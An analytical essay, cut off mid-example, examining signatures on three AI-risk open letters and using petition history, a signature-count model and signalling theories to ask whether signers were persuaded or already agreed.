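# What Signatures on AI Risk Statements Show About Reach and Elite Endorsement

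## The three statements and how each was organised

Since 2023, non-profit groups worried about advanced artificial intelligence have repeatedly published open letters signed by people who endorse them. Three of these texts became widely known, in large part because of who signed them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, asked AI developers to stop training their strongest systems for six months (the pause letter). Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that combines research with advocacy, published a single sentence about the risk of human extinction from AI (the extinction statement). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (the superintelligence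 statement).

Signed statements are still in use. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed their own letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Fortune (2026) described it as a request for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

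Campaigners treat such lists as evidence about opinion. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, wrote in its newsletter that the breadth of names on the superintelligence statement "demonstrates that opinions are changing". Opinions may be changing, but a list of names cannot establish this alone. What a list shows depends largely on what text the signers saw, who sent it to them, and whether anyone could sign. It also helps to distinguish notable signers, whom the organisers invited or listed by name for their standing, from public signers, who added themselves through an open web form.

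### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is roughly 600 words long and dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them.

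The letter contains more than the call for a pause. It opens with the claim that labs are in an "out-of-control race" and a series of questions about propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might one day replace humanity. It ends with proposals for governments, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Each person signed the whole letter, so it is hard to tell which part a given signer cared about.

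The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, describes the call as aimed at "a very small pool of actors" able to train such systems. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In the FAQs, the institute suggests using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gives no figure.

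Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter. They consulted the heads of several AI-focused non-profits, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) identifies Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, as a leader of the effort. The other signers did not help write the letter. According to the institute, they learned of it only when asked to sign.

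The institute planned to circulate the letter privately under embargo and then publish it widely. Somebody shared it on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added false names. By the morning of 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported on the letter for Fortune, it had more than 1,100 signatures. The institute left the web form open to everyone, so tens of thousands of names from the general public were eventually added to a list that began with invited experts.

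### The extinction statement

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, initiated the second statement. The Center for AI Safety wrote it and released it on 30 May 2023. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that human extinction from AI had been taboo for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long. Its signers agree that the world should make reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" a priority, along with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no pause, threshold or regulator, requires nothing of anyone in particular, and does not commit signers to a view of how large the risk is. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger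 claim than the one people signed, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". A person can think both dangers deserve priority without thinking them equal.

The Center kept the text short on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The Center wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the nature of the danger or the remedies. Hendrycks also told Fortune that with longer statements "people might object to small details". Several heads of AI companies who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought the lack of detail was a large part of the attraction because it left the companies' options open.

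The Center supplied a preamble instead of detail, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the Center explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI and that it hopes to open up discussion.

The organisers of the extinction statement gathered signatures through personal networks. Roose reported that they first showed the sentence to a few prominent AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had just left Google so that he could speak more freely. It then reached several of the major AI labs, where some employees signed. The Center's website also had a sign-up form, but the published list was never meant as a petition. Each signer appears on it as either an AI scientist or one of the "Other Notable Figures", so the statement has, in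 effect, no signers from the general public.

### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute adopted the short format for its second attempt, the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". A short introduction gives the reasons, which include economic displacement, loss of liberty, national security risks and possible extinction.

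The statement doesn't name an addressee, though only governments could enforce a prohibition. The institute doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions hold, or how. It also defines the central term, superintelligence, in two ways. On the statement's page, it means outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in the launch press release it means outperforming them on "most", a noticeably lower threshold.

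The statement was launched on 22 October 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's website also gives two other dates. Its index of open letters says 22 September 2025, and the web copy of the press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is dated 27 March 2026. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared on the morning of 22 October, and the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives the same date. The September date is especially confusing because AI researchers published a different open letter that month, during the United Nations General Assembly, as a news-agency report on SpaceDaily noted.

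Signers and organisers described the request differently. Russell, who signed, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same release, Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it". Both readings fit the text, which calls for a prohibition that can be lifted.

The institute had gathered its notable signers before the launch, more than 800 of them according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). This time the public could sign from the first day, either on the main website or through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, whose signatures the institute added to its own total. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a discussion forum post from the evening of the launch, directed readers to both. The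 institute also released a national opinion poll the same day, so that journalists received the list of names and a measure of public feeling together.

| Statement | Became public | Length | Request | Addressee | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | about 600 words | Six-month pause in training systems beyond GPT-4 | AI labs, then governments | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | 22 words | Recognition of extinction risk as a global priority | None named | more than 350 |
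| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | 30 words | Prohibition until two conditions hold | None named | 134,015 |

The two large counts are running totals from the Future of Life Institute's website in August 2026. Roose gave the extinction statement's figure on the day of its release. The gap between 350 and 134,015 mostly reflects who could sign, so it is weak evidence of which text had more support.

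### From a demand to a coalition

The organisers of the earliest statement demanded an action, those of the second wanted to establish that serious people were worried, and those of the third wanted to show how many different kinds of people were worried. The Center for AI Safety describes the three similarly. In its account, the pause letter called for a specific policy on a clear timetable, its own statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, and the superintelligence statement combined a broad coalition with a call for action.

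The aim of the pause letter is hard to establish. In the first week, the Future of Life Institute wrote that its "central hope" was for the racing companies to pause and coordinate. Six months later, no pause had happened, and Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. In an interview from the same month, which AIPressRoom reposted, he said the "key goal" was "to mainstream the conversation" so that people felt safe voicing their concerns. This later account deserves some suspicion, because an organiser whose demand has failed has reason to remember a more modest one. But the institute's first-week document also claimed that the letter had "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern". Probably the letter had both aims from the start, and Tegmark later emphasised the one that had succeeded.

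The Center for AI Safety adopted that surviving aim but dropped the demand. Hendrycks called the extinction statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then expressed their worries only in private. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 preamble reused the Center's sentence of purpose almost word for word. Its main change was to describe the growing number of experts and public figures as opposing "a rush to superintelligence", where the 2023 version had described them as taking severe risks seriously.

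The Center for AI Safety had announced a "historic coalition" before 2025, but its members were mostly scholars in fields such as philosophy, economics, physics and climate science. In the 2025 press release, Hardin mentioned faith leaders, actors, retired military officers and political opponents alongside the AI researchers. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, argued in the same release that the companies were out of step with the public, scientists and religious leaders. To make that case, the institute needed signatories from each of those groups, and more computer scientists would have added little.

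Gaining breadth made the institute's demand less precise. In 2023 it had asked identifiable companies to do a particular thing by a particular time. The 2025 demand is far more drastic but has no deadline, technical threshold or addressee. The Center for AI Safety reports that critics including the policy writer Dean Ball objected that it gave no detail on how a moratorium would work, and that the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work the details out.

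### Four readings of a signature

A signature on one of these statements can be interpreted in four ways. The statement, or the campaign around it, may have persuaded the signer. Or the signer may have already held the view, and the organisers merely collected the name. Some see signing chiefly as a signal among elites, a public way to tell colleagues and rivals that they would not be alone in speaking up or slowing down. Sceptics see it as easy publicity, since signing takes almost no effort and draws attention to the cause, the organiser or the signer.

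The elite-signal reading relies on common knowledge, an idea from game theory. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A hundred researchers may each worry in private while believing the other ninety-nine do not. If only one of them saw the results of an anonymous survey, the survey would correct that person's belief and change little else. A public list of names can correct everyone's belief and show each of them that the others' beliefs have been corrected too.

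All four readings are about people who signed. A statement's reach is the number of people who came across it, whether or not they signed, so it includes someone who saw a headline about the pause letter and soon forgot it. The signature totals also lack a denominator, which would be the number of people the organisers asked or the number who could have signed. Without one, 350 names might be nearly everyone the Center approached or a small fraction of them.

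Some of these readings are compatible. A signer who already agreed with the statement can also be sending a signal and enjoying the publicity. But persuasion and prior agreement exclude each other for any one person and belief, because the statement either changed that person's mind or did not.

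## Signatures as evidence of persuasion or of prior agreement

Signature lists don't record what signers believed before they read a statement, so they can't show whether it persuaded them. However, a few famous signers have left dated interviews and essays, and an opinion poll and some simple arithmetic provide evidence about the American public. Both kinds of evidence suggest that most signers signed because they already agreed. They leave much more room for persuasion among people who never signed.

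### The organisers' case for persuasion

The organisers' theory is that journalists report a text because respected experts have signed it. Readers who had assumed that nobody serious worried about AI would then learn that some experts do, and some would reconsider. A few of them would sign or speak up too, giving journalists more to report.

Signatures on a statement could themselves persuade people. Most people can't judge for themselves whether AI could escape human control, so they rely on what they think the experts think. If they are wrong about what the experts think, they can learn this from a list of signatures. A reader who starts to worry on learning that Turing Award winners are worried has responded sensibly to evidence. Even the extinction statement, which contains no argument, could persuade people in this way.

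The organisers believe their statements worked. In its first-week FAQs, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the pause letter had drawn intense coverage and "added to momentum for action". As examples from that week, it cited an advocacy group's request that the US Federal Trade Commission stop new GPT releases and a call by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, for a global framework on AI ethics. The Center for AI Safety makes bolder claims in *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing the year. It credits the extinction statement with bringing extinction risk inside the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without being dismissed, and writes that the statement "significantly affected the thinking" of top leaders in the US and Britain.

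The evidence for that last claim is thin. The Center cites a remark by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that his government was looking "very carefully" at the matter. It also cites the White House press secretary's reply to a question about the statement, and a speech in which the president of the European Commission quoted it. All three had plainly heard of the statement, but nothing in the quoted remarks suggests that it changed anyone's mind. The institute's example of UNESCO is even weaker, because the agency used the letter to promote an ethics framework that its member states had already adopted in 2021.

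The Center has a stronger case when it claims an effect on the Overton window, the range of views people feel free to express. But such an effect doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. A researcher who had kept quiet for years might have spoken up in June 2023 because the names on the list made it safe. The Center could fairly count that as a success, even though the researcher would already have agreed with the statement.

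The experts who announced in the spring of 2023 that they had changed their minds are more likely examples of persuasion. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the best known, and both have described how their views changed.

### What changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds

Soon after signing the pause letter, Bengio explained his decision in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" and that his opinion had changed because AI was accelerating unexpectedly.

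Bengio gave a longer account in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which is about keeping control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument and became more aware of the risk, but he stayed content with the direction of his own research. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel threatening.

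When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two, he grew more impressed by its command of language. With GPT-4 he saw clear progress in deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent almost a decade trying to bring to neural networks. OpenAI had probably achieved this with more computing power and data rather than a fundamentally new design. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew over the winter and spring, and he decided to sign.

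So the letter did not cause the change of mind that led Bengio to sign it, since he had already advised the institute on the draft. He gave WNYC Studios much the same explanation, tracing the letter to the unexpected rise of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he and Hinton reached similar conclusions "without talking to each other".

A book by Russell, a respected colleague, persuaded Bengio less than a few weeks with ChatGPT did, so a 600-word letter seems unlikely to have done much by itself. The book may still have mattered, because Bengio already knew Russell's argument when ChatGPT surprised him and could see what the surprise implied.

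Part of his change of mind did come after the pause letter. In the post explaining his signature, he worried mainly about disinformation and the concentration of power. He wrote that he disagreed with much of the literature on existential and long-term risks, and that harms to people alive today were more tangible. Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. In the August essay, he says he read more about AI safety after deciding to sign the letter and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had also spent those months giving interviews and arguing with colleagues, so the campaign around the letter may well have pushed him further, in which case signing and defending it persuaded him more than its text did.

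Hinton's change of mind also came before the letter. TIME (2023) dates his "slow eureka moment" to February 2023, when he realised that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and merely smaller in scale. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". A Google language model called PaLM then shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reported a more technical reason that Hinton gave at a conference in May. Many copies of one model can run at once and immediately share what each learns, while people have to teach each other slowly.

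Hinton did not sign the pause letter. In early May, Fortune (2023) reported that he considered AI an existential risk and thought a pause "utterly unrealistic". At the end of the month he signed the extinction statement. Anyone using the two lists to date his change of mind would place it between late March and 30 May, at least a month too late. During that interval, the text available to sign changed, rather than his view.

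The same goes for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. As Fortune (2023) noted when he signed the extinction statement, he had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He was objecting to the letter's proposed remedy, and the extinction statement proposed none. His signature is therefore poor evidence that he had become more worried.

Bengio and Hinton both explained themselves after the event, and scientists would rather credit evidence than their colleagues for changing their minds. Still, the dates they gave are fairly credible. Bengio published his first explanation within weeks. Hinton told CBS News in March that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. At a talk in Cambridge that spring, he said he had changed his mind "a few months ago",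 the New Statesman reported, which is consistent with February.

However, two people are too few to generalize from, and journalists wrote about them because they were eminent. A junior researcher who read the pause letter in April and changed her mind would probably have left no public trace. Better models also did not lead every expert to sign. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told US senators that recent advances had led him and his Turing Award co-winners, Hinton and Yann LeCun, to revise their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, but LeCun signed neither of the 2023 statements.

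### Petitions as a search for supporters

The history of petitions offers a more general reason to expect prior agreement. In *Recruitment by Petition*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that people keep sending petitions to rulers who ignore them because rulers are often not the main audience. The organisers of a new cause don't know who agrees with them, and potential supporters don't know how many others feel the same way or whether joining is safe. A canvasser who carries a short declaration from person to person solves both problems. Few signers go looking for the document, which Carpenter describes as "the petition that seeks the signatory". Those who agree sign, and the organisers get a list of people they can ask for time, money or votes.

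His main example is the American campaign against slavery. In 1836 the House of Representatives adopted a "gag rule", under which it set antislavery petitions aside without considering them. The number of antislavery petitions still rose, from 159 in the two Congresses before the rule to more than 5,000 in the next one, which suggests that campaigners were not only trying to persuade Congress. They also often kept the original petition and sent Congress a copy. In Cayuga County, New York, an organiser apparently wrote out every name in his own hand for Washington and kept the real signatures. Defenders of slavery called such copies fraudulent, but keeping the original helped campaigners find supporters in the county.

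Carpenter expects organisers with this aim to seek prominent names first, because those names reassure later signers. He also expects them to use moderate or ambiguous wording that people who only partly agree can accept. More than three quarters of the antislavery petitions sent before the gag rule asked for abolition in the District of Columbia, a far smaller demand than the immediate emancipation the movement's leaders wanted. The organisers of the AI statements also started with eminent names, and the Center used a sentence with few details to reject.

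Those first signers came largely from the organisers' own networks. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, report that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter. The other two statements also began with private approaches. These people signed before there was any news coverage of the statements, so coverage cannot have persuaded them, and their number is no evidence about the later links in the organisers' causal chain. The text itself, or the person who sent it, may have persuaded a few. But organisers naturally ask people they expect to say yes, and the early signers who answered Struckman and Kupiec mostly described worries of their own, often different from the letter's.

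Some of the organisers' language fits this reading better than their causal claims do. The institute's phrase "undercurrent of concern" and the Center's remark that people find it hard to voice such worries both presuppose that the concern already existed. People who hadn't signed shared it too. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, a reply to the pause letter, Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, reported that many people there had discussed slowing down or even forcefully advocated it.

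Carpenter's own material also contains the best historical case for persuasion. In March 1561 the small Protestant community of Nîmes, in southern France, presented the town's leaders with a list of demands. At the meeting 133 citizens signed it, and 188 more soon followed. Carpenter accepts the historian Allan Tulchin's view that the arguments persuaded many townspeople. He suspects that the names helped too, because people of higher status tended to sign earlier. But the order of names is weak evidence, because organisers who visited the nobles first would have produced the same pattern even if everyone already agreed.

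A contemporary in Nîmes observed that many people did not know which religion to follow. Such people have no earlier view for a petition to confirm or change. If they form one while reading it, that still counts as persuasion. Much of the public may be in this position on superintelligence.

Carpenter presents his theory as a plausibility exercise, with cases chosen to illustrate it. His most interesting statistical result comes from comparing antislavery petitions with the 1844 county votes for the Liberty Party, the first American antislavery party. Regressions using petitions from 1837–39 accounted for 33% of the variation in those votes, against 24% for petitions from the years around the election. The early petition drives may have built the party's support, but Carpenter concedes that they may simply have been the first measure of "pre-existing sentiment".

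### A model of the signature count

Private invitations explain the notable signers. For the much larger number of public signers, it helps to write the count as a product:

$$\text{signatures} = N \times e \times a \times s$$

Here *N* is the population, *e* is the share of it that sees the statement, *a* is the share of those people who agree with it after reading it, and *s* is the share of those in agreement who sign.

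Agreement has two sources. A share *a*₀ of readers agreed beforehand, and the statement persuades a fraction *p* of the rest, so that *a* = *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀)*p*. If newly persuaded readers are as likely to sign as old supporters, exposure and effort cancel out, and the persuaded make up this share of signers:

$$\frac{(1-a_0)\,p}{a_0+(1-a_0)\,p}$$

For the superintelligence statement, *a*₀ can be set at 0.64. Hardin reported, from a poll released with the statement, that 64% of Americans already held a view close to it. Suppose the statement persuades one in twenty of the others, which seems high for 30 words. Of every 1,000 people who see it, 640 already agreed and 18 of the other 360 change their minds. The persuaded are then 18 of 658 supporters, or about 3% of signers.

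Now suppose that only 10% agreed beforehand. Of 1,000 readers, 100 already agreed and 45 of the other 900 change their minds, so 45 of the 145 who now agree, or about 31%, were persuaded. The statement is as persuasive as before, and the share differs only because more readers were left to persuade.

| Agreed beforehand | 1% of the rest persuaded | 5% persuaded | 20% persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
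| 10% | 8% | 31% | 64% |
| 30% | 2% | 10% | 32% |
| 64% | 0.6% | 3% | 10% |

The percentages in the body of the table are the share of signers whom the statement persuaded. A popular demand will therefore mostly attract people who already agreed, however well the organisers write it.

Converts may be keener to sign than people who have agreed for years, but if 64% already agreed and one in twenty of the rest were persuaded, converts would need to sign at about 36 times the rate of existing supporters to make up half the list. The bias may well favor existing supporters instead, since people who already care about AI risk are more likely to come across the form.

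A more serious problem is that some of the 64% may never have thought about superintelligence before a pollster asked them. If only 10% of Americans had a settled view, the top row of the table is the better guide, and nearly a third of signers may have formed their opinion from the statement. The 3% figure is a fair estimate only if poll answers reflect real beliefs.

About 171 million Americans, or 64% of the country's roughly 267 million adults, apparently agree with the superintelligence statement. Its 134,015 signatures equal roughly one for every 1,275 of those people, even on the false assumption that every signer is American. More than 99.9% of those who agree therefore either never saw the form or did not fill it in.

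Because that unsigned majority is so large, changes in opinion barely affect the total. If the statement had persuaded one in ten of the unconvinced instead of one in twenty, with the same exposure and effort, the institute would have gained about 3,700 more names. If twice as many people had seen it, the institute would have gained 134,000 more. It is also impossible to separate exposure from effort using the count alone. The total would be the same if half of all American adults had seen the statement and one in 655 of those who agreed had signed, or if 1% had seen it and one in 13 of those who agreed had signed.

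In *When Canvassers Became Activists*, Carpenter and Moore (2014) studied more than 8,500 antislavery petitions and found that women collected at least 50% more signatures than men who carried the same requests in the same places. Because the text and the local population were alike, the difference must lie mostly in who asked and how. Carpenter and Moore point to the women's persuasiveness as well as their networks. Some of the additional signers may therefore have changed their minds, but a canvasser would have persuaded them in person, which a web form can't do.

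The statement could still have persuaded many people. If a tenth of American adults saw it and it persuaded one in twenty of those who disagreed, it would have changed about 480,000 minds. At the signing rate that fits the total number of signatures, only around 3,700 of those people would have signed, and the other 97% of signers would have agreed all along. The campaign could also have collected the same signatures without persuading anybody.

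### Evidence that could separate the two readings

If signatures mostly reflect prior agreement, the same people should keep reappearing, because organisers go back to known supporters. Signers do reappear across statements. Bengio's name was first on the pause letter, and he signed a second statement that May (Fortune, 2023) and another in 2025. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, signed both of the Future of Life Institute's texts. These repeat signatures add nothing to the number of people persuaded, and adding up the totals of several statements counts the same supporters more than once.

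If people were being persuaded, we would expect new names on later statements, especially those of people who had earlier refused to sign. But the organisers changed both the wording and the people they invited each time, so the three statements cannot provide a clean test, which would need people who refused to sign a text and later signed the same one. Hinton comes close, since he thought a six-month pause unrealistic in 2023 and signed a call for a prohibition in 2025. He may have come to think that governments could stop the race, or he may have decided that the demand was worth making anyway. Either campaigning or progress in AI could have changed his position over those two-plus years.

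Signers' earlier public remarks are more informative. A signer who already agreed should have said similar things before the statement appeared, while one who was persuaded by it should have been silent or sceptical and then changed soon afterwards, ideally naming the statement as the reason. But silence is ambiguous, because researchers had long treated the subject as taboo, and Carpenter observes that people conceal their views when honesty might harm their reputation. Someone who first spoke up in June 2023 might have been persuaded, or might have agreed all along and finally felt able to say so. Private letters and anonymous surveys from before the statement would be better evidence than public remarks.

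The best evidence would come from a survey that questioned the same people before and after a statement. If signatures reflect prior agreement, the eventual signers will already agree in the first round, and people who see the statement will shift no more than people who don't. If signatures reflect persuasion, those who see it will shift more. The survey needs this comparison group because other events also change opinions. OpenAI released GPT-4, which Bengio says changed his view, about two weeks before the pause letter became public. In a simple before-and-after survey, any effect of GPT-4 on opinion would have looked like an effect of the letter. Even with a comparison group, people who follow AI news are more likely both to see the statement and to be changing their minds for other reasons. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing the text to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

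Statements can also put people off, so such a survey would measure the net effect. Carpenter notes that a controversial name near the top of a petition may deter people who dislike that person, and Bengio felt he had to explain why he had signed alongside people whose politics he opposed.

The survey would also need to be large. If 64% agree beforehand and the statement persuades one in twenty of the rest, agreement among those who see it rises by only 1.8 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 3 points in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people. If only a tenth of the country sees the statement, national agreement rises by less than 0.2 points. That rise would represent the same 480,000 people, but it would be far too small for such a poll to detect. A ten-point jump in national polls would be much more than persuasion on this scale could explain.

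## Signatures as a signal among elites

A list of names can change what its readers believe about each other, which can matter even if it changes nobody's mind about AI. Organisers gave this as a purpose in two of the three introductions. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the extinction statement was "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute used the same term in 2025 about people who oppose a rush to superintelligence. Neither organiser mentioned changing opinions of AI in these sentences.

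If signatures are meant as a signal among elites, the audience that matters is the small group of researchers and executives who could act but would rather not act alone.

### Why private agreement is not enough

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe uses a bus ride to show how common knowledge differs from many people knowing the same thing. Two co-workers are riding home on a crowded bus, one near the front door and one near the back. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to have a drink. Each wants to go only if the other comes too, and they have to decide before the doors close. If both hear the shout but neither knows whether the other heard it, both may stay on the bus. Even if each sees the other look up, each may wonder whether the other saw them look up too. Once they catch each other's eye, they can both get off.

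A newspaper story about a signed statement works like the eye contact, because each researcher who reads it can assume that colleagues have read it too. Chwe found a similar effect in American television advertising. Companies selling products that people prefer when others use them paid more per viewer to advertise on the most popular programmes, where every viewer knows that millions of others are watching. Press coverage could therefore help a statement work as a signal among researchers even if it persuaded no member of the public. Researchers who found the same names on an obscure web page would have no reason to think that their colleagues had seen them.

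The economist Timur Kuran explains why people might be so wrong about their colleagues' views. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's real preference. People deciding what to say in public care about the outcome, their reputation and the discomfort of being dishonest. One person's statement rarely affects the outcome, so in practice people weigh reputation against discomfort. If a view seems unpopular, some people who hold it will hide it, which makes it seem even less popular.

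Opinions that people hide in this way can surface very quickly. Kuran's best-known case is the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. A few months after the Berlin Wall opened, 76% of East Germans told pollsters that the revolution had completely surprised them, although many of them had taken part in it.

David Krueger recalls that AI researchers feared for their careers if they mentioned extinction, which fits this pattern. But Kuran's theory implies that the pressure can also run the other way. Once a worry is respectable in a company and the chief executive has signed, employees who are not worried have a reason to sign anyway or to keep quiet. A list that corrects the impression that few colleagues are worried can then make worry seem more common than it is.

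### Ten company leaders

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences between people can decide whether a hidden view becomes public. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to signing a letter.

Suppose ten company leaders all privately favour a statement. One will sign alone, so her threshold is 0. The next needs to see one other name, the next two, and so on up to a leader who needs to see nine. Once the first leader signs, the leader with a threshold of 1 signs too. Those two names are enough for the next leader, and this continues until all ten have signed.

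If just one threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first leader still signs, but nobody else is willing to sign second, so the list stops at one name.

| Names already public | Leaders willing to be on the list (thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9) | Leaders willing to be on the list (thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

A list keeps growing as long as more leaders are willing to be on it than have signed. In the right-hand column, the list stalls at one name, but it would start growing again if a second name were added.

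The two groups have nearly the same average threshold, 4.5 and 4.6, yet a journalist who counted signatures would report a united industry in one case and a lone eccentric in the other. A short list is therefore weak evidence that few people agree, and a long list is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks, since the tenth leader signed only because nine others had.

An organiser can remove the problem by collecting names in private. She asks each leader how many others would have to sign, then finds the largest group in which every member would have enough co-signers. In the second group this is all ten leaders, and she publishes their names together so that nobody appears on a list that is too short for them. Alternatively, she could persuade just the two leaders with thresholds of 2 to sign at the same moment as the first. Three names would then be public, and the remaining seven leaders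 would follow one at a time. Organisers therefore have good reason to spend most of their effort on the first few names.

All three AI statements began with private approaches of this kind. The method depends on secrecy until the release and on genuine names, and the pause letter had problems with both. An early leak exposes the first signers before the cautious ones have joined. A false name also does more harm here than in an ordinary petition, where it only adds one to the total. If the third name on the leaders' list is a prank, the leader who will sign only after three others will do so when only two really have, and later signers will rely on her signature.

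In practice, a person's threshold for signing depends on who has already signed as well as on how many. The head of an AI company probably cares far more about the signatures of two direct rivals than about those of 200 professors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared together on the extinction statement. Each could see that signing would not make him look like the only worried executive in the industry.

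Employees of AI companies have used this reasoning openly. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept the military terms Anthropic had refused on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Staff at the two companies published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", accusing the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that its rival would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quoted the letter as saying that such pressure could work only "if none of us know where the others stand". The organisers verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous.

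By the first Thursday evening, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter. The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This growth could mean that employees were waiting for others to sign first, or that most of them had not heard of the letter by Thursday.

### What a government can learn from the count

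Signers usually want to influence a government as well as each other. The government wants to know whether the danger is real, but it can see only how many people signed.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann modelled this situation in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993). Each person in the model has a little private information about whether the current policy is a bad one. Political action takes effort, so people with moderate views act only if their information is worrying enough, while people with extreme views act whatever they have learned because they already want the policy changed. A sensible leader therefore subtracts the number of extremists she expects to act and changes course only if enough moderates seem to have acted too.

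In Lohmann's model, officials learn from the signatures they did not expect. If they expect 1,000 committed campaigners to sign any letter against AI companies, they learn very little from a list of 1,050 names, but they could learn a great deal from a list of 300 people who normally defend those companies. A government may therefore learn less from a long public petition than from a short list of insiders.

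Marco Battaglini, an economist, reached a more pessimistic result in *Public Protests and Policy Making* (2017), which covers petitions as well as protests. If each citizen's information is too imprecise, the policymaker learns nothing from the count, however many citizens there are. Many weak pieces of evidence normally add up to a strong one, but here people who want action sooner than the government does have a reason to sign even when their own evidence is reassuring.

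As a simplified example, suppose a government will restrict AI development only if it thinks the chance of serious danger is at least 50%, while workers at AI companies would want restrictions at 20%. Each worker has one piece of private evidence, either alarming or reassuring, that is accurate 60% of the time. The government hopes only workers with alarming evidence will sign.

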